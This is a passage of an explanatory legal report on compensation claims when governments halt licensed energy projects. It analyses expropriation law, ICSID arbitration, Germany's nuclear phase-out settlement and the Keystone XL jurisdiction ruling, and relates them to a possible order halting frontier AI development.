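# Compensation claims after governments halt licensed energy projects, and what they imply for an order to halt frontier AI development

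## How a compensation claim works when a state stops a project

Governments sometimes stop an energy project that they had licensed or invited. A new law or a new minister may close a power station that has years left on its permit, or end an oil project after a company has spent heavily on exploring the field. The owner can claim compensation from the state. National courts hear some of these claims, and others go to international arbitrators if the owner is foreign and the state has agreed to arbitrate.

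Nobody has a full count of compensation claims over halted projects. UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, lists 1,463 known claims by foreign investors under treaties up to the end of 2025, at least 56 of them filed that year (*Update on investor–State arbitrations*, 2026). Only some of these concern a halted project. The list can also miss cases that the parties keep secret, and it leaves out claims that rest only on a contract or a national investment law (UNCTAD, 2025).

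An order to stop frontier AI development (training general-purpose AI models at least as capable as the best that now exist) would raise many of the same legal questions. Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout* (2026), a law firm's briefing for investors, already applies investment treaties to the data centres that AI models need.

### The forms a halt can take

A halt is any state act that stops a project, and its form affects what the owner can later claim.

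When the state refuses a pending application, the applicant has spent money but may not yet have a right to operate, so the state may have taken little. Refusing to renew an existing permit is more serious. UNCTAD's *Expropriation* (2012) describes *Tecmed v. Mexico*, in which an environmental authority refused to renew a hazardous-waste landfill's permit. The arbitrators found the refusal disproportionate because the owner had lost everything and its breaches of the permit had not endangered public health or the ecological balance.

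A state can revoke a permit that the owner already holds, as the United States did with the Keystone XL pipeline. It can also revoke the legal act on which a whole project depends. After long local protests, Peru revoked the decree behind the Santa Ana silver mine, and according to Quinn Emanuel, a tribunal treated the revocation as an expropriation.

A legislature may instead set an end date, as the Dutch parliament did for coal-fired power. The plant keeps running and earning in the meantime, so the state can argue that the notice period partly compensated the owner. A ban prohibits an activity for everyone, as Italy's did for oil drilling near its coast. Bans and end dates overlap, since a ban can take effect years after the vote.

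Last, the state may suspend a project temporarily, but the owner's loans and contracts continue during the suspension. Ontario imposed a moratorium on offshore wind when the developer Windstream already held a contract to sell its electricity. The tribunal in *Windstream Energy v. Canada* faulted the government for doing relatively little afterwards to resolve the scientific uncertainty it had given as its reason, and for leaving the company in legal limbo. Quinn Emanuel puts the award at 25.2 million Canadian dollars.

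### Lawful halts that still require payment

A state can owe compensation for expropriation, the taking of property, without having broken the law. Expropriation is direct if the state seizes the asset or transfers the title, and indirect if the owner keeps the title but loses control of the investment or all or nearly all of its value. UNCTAD sets out four conditions that make an expropriation lawful under international law: a public purpose, no discrimination, due process and compensation.

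If the state fails to meet one of the conditions for a lawful taking, the taking is unlawful and the state owes reparation for a wrong rather than compensation for a lawful act. The Permanent Court of International Justice drew this distinction in the *Chorzów Factory* case in 1928. The two amounts differ in theory, but UNCTAD notes that in many cases tribunals base both on the fair market value of what the owner lost.

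States owe nothing for many halts. Under the police powers principle, good-faith, non-discriminatory regulation for public welfare is not expropriation, even when it harms an owner as much as expropriation would. Much of the argument in a halt case is about whether the measure is this kind of regulation or an expropriation.

Asking for money is also different from asking a court to cancel the order. An owner who wins compensation is paid, but the project stays closed. If the court cancels the order instead, the owner gets the permit back, or at least a new decision, though the government may halt the project again with better reasons. A single court may be able to grant only one of these remedies. In *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the law that sped up the country's nuclear exit but found that it breached the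 right to property. Clean Energy Wire reported that the utilities had to seek their money in separate civil suits.

The usual remedy in investment treaty arbitration is money rather than an order to issue a permit or repeal a law, according to Quinn Emanuel. A government that loses can therefore keep its halt in force if it pays. An owner who mainly wants to keep operating is better off going to the national courts first, and doing so early, because arbitrations administered by ICSID take an average of 47 months from registration to conclusion (ICSID, 2026).

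### Three routes to payment

The first route is domestic constitutional or property law. Both local and foreign owners can normally use it, though each country decides what counts as property and when a restriction requires the state to pay compensation. In the United States, for example, a regulation that burdens property heavily enough is a regulatory taking, and the Constitution requires the government to pay for it.

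A contract or statute may also entitle the owner to payment. A concession agreement can fix what the state owes if it ends the project early, and a law that closes an industry can set up its own compensation scheme. This is often the simplest claim, because the owner need only show that the contract or statute covers what happened. Only parties to the contract, or people the statute names, can make this claim.

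Contract claims do not automatically become treaty claims. Tribunals distinguish what a state does as a contracting party, such as paying late, from what it does with powers that no private party has, such as passing a decree. In *Waste Management v. Mexico*, one of several awards UNCTAD quotes on this point, the tribunal held that an investor facing a plain breach of contract should sue in the ordinary way, and that expropriation comes into question only if that path is closed in law or in practice. A state that halts a project by statute or revocation is usually using powers that no private party has, so investors face less difficulty on this point than in disputes over unpaid bills.

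The third route is investor-state arbitration, in which a foreign investor sues a state before a tribunal that the state agreed to in a treaty, law or contract. The World Bank's International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID) handles many of these cases. It supplies the rules and staff, and arbitrators appointed for each case decide the outcome. ICSID reports that it had registered 1,085 cases by the end of 2025, 43 per cent of them in the oil, gas, mining and power industries.

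The procedure is in the ICSID Convention, which the United Kingdom reprints in its *Arbitration (International Investment Disputes) Act 1966*. The investor files a request, and the Secretary-General registers it unless the dispute is plainly outside ICSID's jurisdiction. Unless the parties agree otherwise, each side appoints one arbitrator and the two sides choose a president together. The tribunal rules on its own jurisdiction and then on the claim. The losing party cannot appeal, but it can ask a new committee to annul the award, only on narrow grounds such as corruption, a serious departure from basic procedure or a failure to give reasons. By ICSID's count, committees had annulled 26 of the 523 awards rendered under the Convention, in whole or in part, by the end of 2025.

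In a treaty case, the investor usually relies on the rule against uncompensated expropriation, fair and equitable treatment (FET), or both. FET is a duty not to treat foreign investors arbitrarily or abusively, deny them justice, or discriminate against them on manifestly wrongful grounds. It also protects legitimate expectations, meaning an investor's reasonable reliance on what the state said or did. UNCTAD's *Fair and Equitable Treatment* (2012) adds that tribunals balance these expectations against the state's right to regulate. An investor who has kept much of a project's value, and so cannot show expropriation, may still prove a breach of FET.

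### Who may use arbitration

A domestic company normally has no treaty claim against its own state. Article 25 of the ICSID Convention covers only disputes between a member state and a national of another member state, and it excludes individuals who hold both states' nationalities. If one law closes two identical plants, the foreign owner may be able to bring an arbitration claim that the local owner cannot.

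The Convention makes an exception for local companies under foreign control. Governments often require an investor to set up a company in the country, and the parties can agree to treat that company as foreign. Of the 175 ICSID cases that invoked a contract, 79 had at least one claimant of this type, according to ICSID.

Foreign shareholders can also claim in their own name, but the investment is then their shares, not the company's assets. In *GAMI v. Mexico*, also in UNCTAD's survey, the state had expropriated five sugar mills from a Mexican company in which the American claimant held about 14 per cent. Taking even one mill would have been an expropriation of the company's property, but the shareholder had to show that its shares had suffered a loss equivalent to expropriation, and it failed to do so.

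A domestic owner may be able to gain treaty protection by moving its shares to a holding company abroad before a dispute is foreseeable, depending on the treaty. Once the dispute is foreseeable, Quinn Emanuel warns, a tribunal may treat the restructuring as an abuse of process.

Mehranvar (2026), in *Ending Investor-State Dispute Settlement Mechanisms*, criticizes this privilege. She argues that arbitration gives a narrow class of foreign investors a forum that nobody else can use, and that it departs from an old rule of customary law under which foreigners had to try the local courts first. She would have investors rely on those courts and on political risk insurance, under which the insurer bears the loss when a state expropriates. Her point that access is unequal is hard to dispute, since it follows from Article 25. Whether this justifies abolishing arbitration depends on how far one trusts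 national courts to rule against their own governments, which varies by country.

Choosing one route can rule out others. Consent to ICSID arbitration excludes other remedies unless the parties agree otherwise, although a state may require the investor to go through local proceedings first. Some treaties also contain a "fork in the road" clause, under which an investor who chooses one forum loses access to the other.

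### Five questions, and an invented plant

Suppose a company holds a licence to run a gas-fired power plant until 2045. In 2035 the legislature orders every gas plant in the country to close by the end of that year and offers no compensation. The company is local, but a foreign parent owns all of it. The two countries have an investment treaty that provides for ICSID arbitration. What the owners can recover depends on five questions.

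National law determines what rights the company and its parent held, even in an international case, because investment treaties protect rights but don't create them. Here the company owns a building and holds a licence with ten years to run. If the licence let the government withdraw it at any time without payment, the company's right was weaker from the start. Its parent company holds shares in it. If the parent also owns other businesses in the country, the state will argue that the tribunal must weigh the loss against all the parent's assets there, not just this plant.

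**Who can hear the case?** The local company can go to its national courts. The parent can go to ICSID if the treaty covers shares and was in force at the right time. If the parent were domestic, it would have no treaty claim. ICSID reports that 20 per cent of the disputes its tribunals had decided by the end of 2025 failed for lack of jurisdiction.

**What rule did the state break?** In the national courts, the company may not need to show any fault, only that the constitution requires payment for a burden this heavy. The parent company can argue indirect expropriation, since a power plant that may never run again is worth little more than its site and its scrap. It can also claim a breach of fair and equitable treatment (FET). That claim will be stronger if a minister promised in writing that the plant could run its full term than if the parent relied only on the general law. The state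 will reply that the closure applied to everyone and served the public. Results on such points are hard to predict. Investors won at least in part in 49 per cent of all disputes that ICSID tribunals have decided, but HSF Kramer's *ICSID caseload statistics 2026* (2026) shows that their success rate fell from 57 to 37 per cent between the last two financial years, a drop the law firm says may be due to chance.

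The owners and the state will disagree about how much the loss is worth. The owners will ask for the income from the ten lost years. The state will point to what the owners spent and have not earned back, and to the chance that the plant would have closed early anyway. Tribunals seldom award the full amount claimed. In about two thirds of the ICSID awards that granted damages, the investor received half of its claim or less, though this may reflect inflated claims as much as cautious tribunals.

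Most states pay the damages they are ordered to pay. An ICSID study cited by Quinn Emanuel found that states complied voluntarily or settled in roughly 90 per cent of the damages awards whose outcome was known. Spain, however, went from eight unpaid awards to fifteen in a single year, and it owes at least 1.3 billion dollars. If the state in the example also refuses to pay, the parent can take its award to the courts of any ICSID member, and those courts must enforce the sum as they would a final judgment of their own. They will still apply their rules on state immunity, which generally let a creditor seize property that a state uses for commerce but not property that serves official functions, so the parent may spend years looking for property it can seize.

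## Showing what was taken: Germany's nuclear phase-out

In 2011, the German parliament set closing dates for every nuclear reactor. The owners lost years of future income, but the state had to compensate them for only a small part of it. Earlier legislation had already limited how much electricity each reactor could still produce, so the owners could claim only for the further losses the 2011 law caused, and only where the constitution protected what was taken.

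### Allowances, an extension and closing dates

In 2000 and 2001 the federal government negotiated an end to nuclear power with the electricity companies, and an act of 2002 put the agreement into law. The act gave each reactor an allowance of electricity that it could still generate, and the reactor had to close once it had used this up. The government calculated the allowances from a standard working life of 32 years, meant to let owners recover their investment and earn a reasonable profit. The act set no closing dates, and owners could transfer allowances, mainly from older reactors to newer ones.

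The government that took office after the 2009 election wanted to keep nuclear power for longer as a bridge to other sources. On 28 October 2010 parliament voted to add more than 1.8 million gigawatt-hours (GWh) to the allowances, about 12 extra years for the average reactor, and the extension took effect in December. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami hit the Fukushima plant in Japan, where three reactor cores melted. Five days later the federal environment ministry announced a three-month moratorium during which Germany's oldest reactors had to stay shut. In July parliament cancelled the 2010 extension and fixed the closing dates. The first group of plants, which included the Krümmel reactor near Hamburg, lost the right to generate electricity on 6 August 2011. The rest were to close in stages by the end of 2022.

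The nuclear subsidiaries of E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall and the company that operated Krümmel challenged the 2011 law in the Federal Constitutional Court, but they did not challenge the 2002 phase-out. The court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) therefore measures their loss against the limited rights they had held since 2002, not against an unlimited right to run a reactor.

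### Why a Swedish state company could complain

The Swedish state indirectly owns Vattenfall's German nuclear subsidiary. German law normally bars state-owned companies from invoking constitutional rights, because the state has to respect those rights and cannot also claim them. That reasoning does not apply to a foreign government, which has no duty to guarantee constitutional rights in Germany. A German public company can also defend its interests inside the administration. Vattenfall had no such access, and the administrative courts could not set aside the statute.

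The Court allowed Vattenfall's German subsidiary to rely on the right to property, but called this an exception. There was a serious argument against it, because the right exists to protect private people and Vattenfall is owned by the Swedish state. The Court based the exception on EU law. A Swedish parent that sets up a German subsidiary is using its freedom of establishment, the right to do business in another member state, and the Court found no sufficient reason to restrict that freedom by denying the subsidiary property protection. A company owned by a state outside the EU could not count on the same treatment.

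### What the owners could call their property

Article 14 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, protected the owners' sites, their power stations and the ability to use them. The Federal Constitutional Court did not treat the operating licences as property, because such a licence lifts a ban on a dangerous activity, and its holder has not earned it by its own effort and has no power to dispose of it. Article 14 also did not protect mere prospects of revenue and profit.

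The allowances were harder to classify. An owner could transfer them only to other German reactors, and without a reactor they were worthless, so they were not separate property. But a reactor earns money only by generating electricity, and the allowance determined how much it could generate. Cutting the allowance therefore restricted the permitted use of the plant, and the constitution protected that use. An owner in this position should base its claim on the plant and its permitted use, because a claim for the loss of the licence alone would have failed.

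One of RWE's allowances had stronger protection because the company had given up a damages claim to get it. RWE received the allowance for its reactor at Mülheim-Kärlich, which had shut for good in 2001, and could use it at other reactors. In return, it dropped its suit against the state of Rhineland-Palatinate and withdrew a licence application.

### Why the closures were not expropriation

In German constitutional law, the state expropriates only if it takes property and acquires it for itself or someone else. Nobody acquired anything when the reactors closed. The 2011 law restricted how owners could use their plants, which is not expropriation even if it destroys nearly all of the property's value. Indirect expropriation in treaty law does not require anyone to gain, so owners whose expropriation claim fails in a national court may still be able to argue it in arbitration over the same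 closure.

Expropriation always requires compensation, while a restriction usually does not. A restriction must still be proportionate, meaning the burden on the owner must be reasonable given the public benefit. It must also respect legitimate expectations and treat owners in the same position equally. A law that would otherwise be disproportionate can be lawful if it includes exemptions, a transition period or, as a last resort, compensation.

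Reactor owners had a weak case that the burden was unreasonable. The state had encouraged nuclear power from the start, and the technology carried extreme risks and an unsolved waste problem, so parliament had especially wide freedom to regulate it. The Court was willing to assume, as the companies argued, that Fukushima had revealed no new danger in German reactors. It still upheld the faster exit, because parliament may respond to public fear of a high-risk technology when weighty interests such as life and health support the measure. It added that a change in public values will often not justify a sudden policy change that devalues protected investments.

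### The extension that parliament could cancel

The cancelled extension was by far the largest loss measured in electricity, at almost twice what remained of the 2002 allowances. Yet the state owed the owners no general compensation for it. They had given nothing in return for the extra allowances, which parliament had granted for reasons of energy, climate and economic policy. They also had little time to adapt their businesses to the extension, since the moratorium came only three months after its publication. Cancelling it also meant 12 fewer years of nuclear risk for the average reactor, which weighed against compensation.

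A company that had expected to sell electricity from an ageing reactor into the 2030s therefore received nothing for those lost sales. It could recover only what it had spent because of the extension.

### The two losses that required compensation

Parliament had created the 2002 allowances to protect the owners and make up for the loss of their right to operate without a time limit. The government had promised undisturbed operation until the owners had used up the allowances. According to the Federal Constitutional Court, a legislature can withdraw a transitional rule of this kind early only if keeping it would seriously harm important public interests, and a new political assessment of known risks is not enough.

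The closing dates left Vattenfall with about 46,000 GWh that none of its reactors would have time to generate, around 66 per cent of its remaining allowance at the end of 2010. RWE was left with between 36,000 and 42,000 GWh, about a fifth of its remaining allowance. The other two large nuclear companies, E.ON and EnBW, had more time than they needed. The Court found no good reason for this difference. Krümmel, the main cause of Vattenfall's shortfall, had to close after about 27 years, the only reactor to fall well short of the standard 32. Krümmel had stood idle before the 2011 law, but this made no difference because the 2002 act had put owners under no time pressure.

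Selling the surplus was not a reasonable option, because the only likely buyers, E.ON and EnBW, could largely dictate the price. Parliament could have avoided the shortfall with little burden on the public. The electricity left unproduced equalled about eight and a half years of one reactor's output, compared with 262 years for all the 2002 allowances together. Parliament could even have kept its final shutdown date and avoided the shortfall by changing the order of the closures.

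The state also had to compensate owners for investments they had made in their plants because of the 2010 extension, if those investments lost their value when parliament cancelled it. Parliament had just encouraged such spending by lengthening the reactors' lives, and owners did not have to expect a reversal before the next election. E.ON and RWE gave examples from three reactors. Without the extension, one of them, Biblis A, would have closed in mid-2011 and would not have been refitted further.

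The owners' reliance on the extension was protected from 28 October 2010, when parliament voted for it, until 16 March 2011, when the ministry announced the moratorium. Money spent earlier was at the owner's own risk, because neither the coalition agreement of October 2009, which promised longer lives for the reactors, nor the bill presented in September 2010 was enough to rely on. A dispute over whether the extension had needed the consent of the upper house did not weaken the owners' position once parliament had voted. The Federal Constitutional Court's press release dates the vote to 8 December 2010, but the judgment and the later settlement date it to October.

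The owners could not recover the same loss twice. If the state paid for unused 2002 allowances, it did not also have to refund the investments made to generate the electricity those allowances covered.

The Court left the closing dates in force and gave parliament until 30 June 2018 to correct the law. Parliament could let some reactors run longer, make sure owners could sell their surplus allowances on reasonable terms, or pay compensation. Any compensation had to be adequate but did not have to match the full value of what the owners had lost.

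### Damages for the three-month moratorium

The companies brought separate suits over the moratorium of March 2011. These challenged the administrative orders that state authorities had issued at the federal ministry's prompting, rather than the later act of parliament. An owner can challenge such an order in the administrative courts immediately, and filing suit normally suspends the order while the court considers it.

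RWE promptly challenged the orders for its two Biblis reactors. In 2013 the higher administrative court in Hesse held them unlawful, partly because the authority had not heard the company first. EnBW and E.ON obeyed their orders without challenging them in court and later sued for damages. Regional courts in Bonn and Hanover dismissed their claims in 2016. Under section 839 of the German Civil Code, a person who wilfully or negligently fails to use an available legal remedy cannot recover any loss the remedy would have prevented.

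The constitutional judgment has a similar rule for statutes. An owner must seek the removal of a disproportionate restriction and cannot choose to accept it in return for money. A company that expects to claim compensation in Germany should therefore challenge the halt itself within the time limit, even if it doubts it will ever reopen the plant.

### Why the repair law of 2018 failed

Parliament chose to pay, and passed a law that promised the owners money for allowances they had neither used nor transferred by the end of 2022, and for the investments they had made in reliance on the extension. The federal environment ministry (Bundesumweltministerium, 2018) had noted in its draft of the law that compensation did not have to equal full value. Vattenfall filed another complaint and won.

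The law had never taken effect, as the Federal Constitutional Court's *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020) explains. Parliament had provided that it would enter into force only once the European Commission, which controls state subsidies in the EU, approved it or stated in binding form that it did not need approval. The Commission's competition department sent only an informal assessment, which is not binding under EU procedure. The ministry nevertheless announced in the official gazette that the law was in force.

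Passing the same text again would not have helped. To qualify for compensation, an owner first had to try to sell its surplus allowances on adequate terms, but it could not know which terms would count as adequate, so it risked either selling too cheaply or receiving nothing. The law also limited compensation to Vattenfall's shares in two closed reactors, half of Krümmel and two thirds of Brunsbüttel, with E.ON holding the rest. It was unclear about how to divide the allowances that the two companies had already transferred or might still transfer, so Vattenfall could have suffered the reduction twice.

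### The settlement of 2021

By this time Vattenfall was also pursuing a claim under the Energy Charter Treaty, a 1994 treaty that protects foreign energy investments. RWE and E.ON could not bring such a claim against Germany because they were German companies. Vattenfall had started the ICSID arbitration in 2012 and sought about €4.7 billion. The tribunal had rejected Germany's objection under EU law in 2018 but had not ruled on liability when the parties suspended the case on 11 March 2021.

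The government and the four companies signed a settlement two weeks later. *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag über die Zahlung eines finanziellen Ausgleichs aufgrund des beschleunigten Atomausstiegs* (Bundesregierung, 2021), the contract that the federal government sent to parliament, sets out the terms. The state agreed to pay €33.22 for each megawatt-hour (a thousandth of a GWh) of unused allowance, and fixed sums for the investments that had lost their value.

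| Company | Unused allowances (€ million) | Devalued investments (€ million) | Total from the state (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | 1,425.4 | – | 1,425.4 |
| RWE | 860.4 | 20 | 880.4 |
| EnBW | – | 80 | 80 |
| E.ON/PreussenElektra | – | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| All four | 2,285.8 | 142.5 | 2,428.3 |

Recharge, an energy news service, gave a different total of €2.29 billion, which covers the unused allowances but not the investments. The German environment ministry's summary of the deal, *Wesentliche Ergebnisse der Gespräche mit den EVU*, gives €1,606 million for Vattenfall alone. This includes €181 million from E.ON, whose subsidiary PreussenElektra bought 13,000 GWh of Vattenfall's allowance at €13.92 per megawatt-hour. The state paid the remaining €19.30 per megawatt-hour, so Vattenfall received the full €33.22 for that electricity too.

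To solve the ownership problem, the contract divided the allowances of Krümmel and Brunsbüttel between Vattenfall and E.ON according to their shares. Each could then use or sell its part without paying the jointly owned operating company. Krümmel's operator also had to refund what E.ON's reactors had paid for earlier transfers.

In return, the companies gave up every claim connected with the 2011 law, known or unknown, under German, EU or international law. They agreed to end their court cases, and Vattenfall had to request an end to the arbitration. Each side paid its own legal costs and half of the tribunal's. A company that later started a treaty arbitration over the settlement would lose its compensation and have to repay anything it had received, with interest. The arbitration ended without a ruling on whether Germany had breached the treaty.

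The closing dates did not change. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Achtzehnten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021), acknowledges that letting some reactors run longer could have reduced the cost to the budget, but rejects that option because it would have defeated the purpose of the exit. In a public statement on the bill, *Compensation for the phaseout of nuclear power* (Bundesregierung), the government ruled out an extension even to protect the climate.

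### Whether Germany paid too much

Critics who say Germany overpaid start from the Court's statement that compensation could be less than full value. In May 2021, parliament's environment committee asked how far the bill respected that statement, according to the agenda item in the Bundesumweltministerium's *Bericht des BMU zu TOP 14 der 109. Sitzung* (2021). Critics can also use the contract to compare prices. E.ON paid €13.92 per megawatt-hour for the same kind of allowance for which the state paid €33.22.

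The two prices are not fully comparable. E.ON was one of only two likely buyers, and the Court had already found that such buyers could largely set the price. PreussenElektra refused to pay more than €13.92 and Vattenfall refused to accept less, so this price reflects a stand-off between two companies more than an open market. The state's price of €33.22 also covers any claim to interest since August 2011 and to a refund of the tax due on the payment. At an assumed rate of 3 per cent a year, ten years of compound interest would account for about a quarter of it.

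The state does not seem to have been generous in the quantity it paid for either. It paid for about 74,300 GWh, including the part that E.ON bought, while the Court had expected Vattenfall and RWE to be left with between 81,000 and 88,000 GWh. The comparison is rough because the Court was forecasting, and by 2021 the companies knew much better what their remaining reactors could still generate.

Svenja Schulze, then environment minister, said the price was well below what the companies had first demanded, Clean Energy Wire reported. That is weak evidence, since claimants often inflate their opening demands and the minister was defending her own deal. The state did pay Vattenfall only about 30 per cent of what it had claimed in the arbitration. RWE, which had no treaty claim, got the same price per megawatt-hour. So access to arbitration did not visibly earn Vattenfall a higher price than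 RWE, though the pending case may have raised the price for both.

Defenders of the deal point out that Germany had already lost in its own court. That loss meant the state had to pay something, but the Court never set an amount. Germany could have passed a third law with a lower price and defended it, perhaps successfully. The government decided against this because it expected the companies to sue again and was unsure how to draft a law that would survive, given the complicated ownership of Krümmel and Brunsbüttel. That was a reasonable judgment after one failed attempt, but settling meant that no court ruled on a lower price.

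## Finding a tribunal with jurisdiction: the two Keystone XL claims

The German utilities had a court that could hear their claims, so their case depended on what they had owned. TC Energy, the Canadian company behind the Keystone XL oil pipeline, had to establish that a tribunal had jurisdiction. The United States did not contest, at the stage the case reached, that the company had an investment in the pipeline. But the treaty protecting that investment had ended less than seven months before President Biden revoked the pipeline's permit.

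In July 2024 a tribunal dismissed the company's claim for lack of jurisdiction. Pipeline & Gas Journal's *TC Energy's $15 Billion Keystone XL Claim Rejected by US Tribunal* puts the claim at more than 15 billion US dollars. A corporation owned by the province of Alberta, which had helped pay for the pipeline, brought a second claim over the same revocation.

### From application to revocation

TransCanada, now TC Energy, applied in September 2008 for the presidential permit it needed to take the pipeline across the US border. The pipeline was to carry up to about 900,000 barrels of crude oil a day from Hardisty in Alberta to Oklahoma and Texas. The stretch from Oklahoma to the Texas coast has operated since 2014, so the later dispute was about the northern part, from the Canadian border to Nebraska.

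The State Department refused the application in January 2012 but left the company free to apply again. The company reapplied in May, and President Obama announced a second refusal in November 2015. In June 2016 the company began an arbitration under NAFTA, the 1994 trade agreement between Canada, Mexico and the United States. It argued that it had legitimately expected to receive the permit, according to the award in the later ICSID case, *TC Energy Corporation and TransCanada Pipelines Limited v. United States of America* (2024).

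That first claim never reached a decision. Six days after Donald Trump became president in January 2017, the company applied for the permit a third time. On 23 March 2017 it signed an agreement with the United States giving up every claim in the arbitration, along with any future claim based on earlier events. The State Department issued the permit the same day. In March 2019 the Trump administration replaced it with a new permit because of problems that had arisen in litigation. Biden revoked the 2019 permit on 20 January 2021, his first day in office.

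### A permit the president could revoke

The 2019 permit let the president revoke it at any time, at his sole discretion. If the case had reached the merits, the United States could have relied heavily on this term. The company's right under national law was weak from the start, and the treaty could not strengthen it. The company had also seen two refusals and one reversal after an election, so it could hardly claim to have overlooked the risk of another reversal.

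TC Energy had two possible answers to the revocation clause. The first was that the clause settles what the president may do under US law, but a treaty tribunal applies international law, and a state can use a lawful power in an arbitrary or discriminatory way. The second relied on the 2017 bargain, in which, the company told the tribunal, the United States had committed to issuing the permit and keeping it in force, and had thereby persuaded the company to drop its first claim. TC Energy said it had not expected a later government to revoke the permit on the same grounds as the 2015 refusal.

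The second argument recalls the allowance that RWE received in Germany for dropping a damages suit. But RWE's allowance was written into a statute, while TC Energy would have had to prove that it was promised the permit would stay in force, and the permit it accepted two years later had a clause allowing revocation at any time. That clause would probably have weakened the expropriation claim most, since the company had never held a secure right to build. A claim that the revocation was unfair in its reasons or manner might have survived. Even then, the clause would have lowered the value of what the company lost, because a buyer pays less for a permit that can be revoked at any time.

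A company that gives up a claim in exchange for a permit should therefore make sure the agreement specifies what happens if the state revokes the permit. The agreement could revive the old claim or set a payment. Vattenfall kept its arbitration suspended until the German settlement was in place. TransCanada permanently released its claim on the day it got the permit, so it could not revive the claim when the permit was revoked.

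### The gap between two treaties

Section A of NAFTA's investment chapter, Chapter 11, set out the three states' duties to investors, such as fair treatment and compensation for expropriation. Section B contained the states' consent to arbitration, which let investors file claims.

The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) replaced NAFTA on 1 July 2020. The Energy Charter Treaty has a sunset clause that protects existing investments after a state leaves, but NAFTA had no such clause. The USMCA sets its own duties towards investors, but it provides arbitration for new disputes only between the United States and Mexico. A Canadian company that wanted to sue the United States therefore had to rely on the transitional rules in Annex 14-C.

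In that annex, each state consents to arbitrate claims over a "legacy investment", meaning one that the investor made while NAFTA was in force and that still existed when the USMCA began. The investor must follow the procedure in Section B and allege "breach of an obligation" under Section A. The consent expired three years after NAFTA ended.

TC Energy had made its investment in time, and it filed its claim in November 2021, well before the consent expired. Biden revoked the permit within the three years but after NAFTA had ended, and a state cannot breach a treaty duty that no longer binds it. So the case depended on whether the annex had kept the duties in Section A in force along with the right to arbitrate.

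### What "breach of an obligation" meant

The tribunal decided by two to one that it had no jurisdiction. Alexis Mourre, the president, and John Crook, the United States' appointee, formed the majority, and Henri Alvarez, TC Energy's appointee, dissented. The majority accepted that the text did not expressly settle the matter, since no sentence in the annex keeps Section A in force after June 2020 or requires the breach to have happened before then. It also refused to start from a presumption for or against jurisdiction.

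The majority read the annex as procedural. When a treaty ends, its duties and its offer to arbitrate normally end with it, so without a transitional rule, an investor wronged in May 2020 could not have filed a claim in July. On this reading, the annex solved that problem by extending the offer to arbitrate for three years, so that investors could bring claims over breaches from before the treaty ended. The annex therefore had a sensible purpose even if it did not extend the duties.

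Alvarez thought that this added a condition the states had not written. He listed four conditions in the annex, all of which TC Energy met: a legacy investment, an alleged breach of Section A, the Section B procedure and a claim within three years. The annex also refers to legacy investments rather than legacy measures or disputes, and the states could easily have limited it to events before July 2020. Everyone agreed that the annex kept part of NAFTA in force, so in his view the ordinary rule on terminated treaties could not determine how much. A tribunal needs both the procedure in Section B and the duties in Section A to judge a claim.

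Both sides could point to something the drafters had left out, but the majority had the better comparisons. The standard US investment treaty of 2012 provides that its terms "shall continue to apply" to existing investments for ten years after it ends, and a US agreement with Morocco uses similarly plain words. The tribunal asked TC Energy at the hearing for any treaty that achieved the same result by implication, but all the company's examples contained express language. The USMCA itself expressly prolongs NAFTA's chapter on reviewing anti-dumping duties. It would be odd for the same drafters to extend NAFTA's investment obligations, and with them parts of NAFTA on intellectual property and financial services, without saying so clearly. Alvarez replied that those other parts would matter only within a legacy claim, and that nobody had shown an actual conflict with the new rules.

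TC Energy also argued that the three-year limit made little sense if the annex covered only old breaches, because NAFTA already had a limitation period. The majority answered that NAFTA's period ran from the day the investor knew, or should have known, of the breach and the loss. Without the three-year limit, claims over old breaches could therefore have surfaced many years later.

Footnote 21 of Annex 14-C is harder for the majority to explain. It bars investors from using the annex if they can claim under Annex 14-E, which gives wider arbitration rights to holders of certain government contracts and covers only events after the USMCA began. If Annex 14-C covered only earlier events, the two annexes could hardly overlap and the footnote would seem unnecessary. The majority suggested that the drafters might have been thinking of breaches that began under NAFTA and continued after it. It also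 suggested that they might have wanted to exclude this group of investors as part of a bargain between the United States and Mexico, though it called that speculation.

The negotiators' papers did not resolve the disagreement. Lauren Mandell, who led the US team on the investment chapter, wrote in a March 2021 email exchange that the annex was meant to cover measures "before AND after" the USMCA's start, though he added that the text could probably be clearer. The majority gave this no weight because it was an internal message, written after the states had signed, and Canada and Mexico had never seen it. Alvarez agreed that it could not prove what the three states had jointly intended, but he found that it matched notes from the negotiations. Canada had accepted three years of "grandfathering" for investor-state arbitration in September 2018. The majority thought that word could just as well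 mean that only the procedure would continue.

The majority's reading is the safer one on the wording, because these states knew how to prolong a treaty duty and had done so elsewhere in the same agreement. Still, the lead US negotiator understood the annex as TC Energy did, so the company's interpretation was not far-fetched when it filed.

### A dismissal without a ruling on the revocation

The United States had asked the tribunal to decide jurisdiction first, and the tribunal agreed in April 2023, so the parties never argued the merits at a hearing. The tribunal made no finding on whether the revocation was arbitrary, discriminatory or an expropriation, or on what the permit was worth. A government therefore cannot cite the award as authority that it may revoke a permit without owing compensation.

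In the jurisdictional phase, TC Energy accused the United States of a "bait and switch", saying that the government had induced it to drop its first claim in return for a permit, then revoked the permit once the company had no forum for a new claim. The tribunal answered that TC Energy had not asked it to find a breach in the earlier dealings, and that such a claim would have been out of time anyway. Nor had the company argued that the revocation was the last step in a breach that began under NAFTA. It could not sue over the revocation itself because NAFTA had ended, and it did not claim that the United States had ended NAFTA in bad faith.

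The tribunal dismissed the claim two years and eight months after TC Energy requested arbitration. TC Energy spent about $3.2 million on lawyers, experts and other expenses in this phase, and the tribunal ordered it to pay the United States about $1.5 million more. The US government's own costs were about $1.2 million, and it defeated a claim for more than $15 billion without having to defend the revocation.

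The C.D. Howe Institute (2024), a Canadian think tank, called this the end of the road for the company, since it could not appeal and NAFTA required investors to waive their right to start claims in domestic courts. The point about appeal is slightly too strong, because the case ran under the ICSID Convention and TC Energy could in principle have asked for annulment. However, the grounds for annulment are narrow, and a tribunal's debatable reading of a treaty is not one of them. The waiver may have done more harm to the company than the lack of an appeal. An investor with a doubtful treaty claim should work out which domestic claims it would give up before it files.

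### Other tribunals and the same annex

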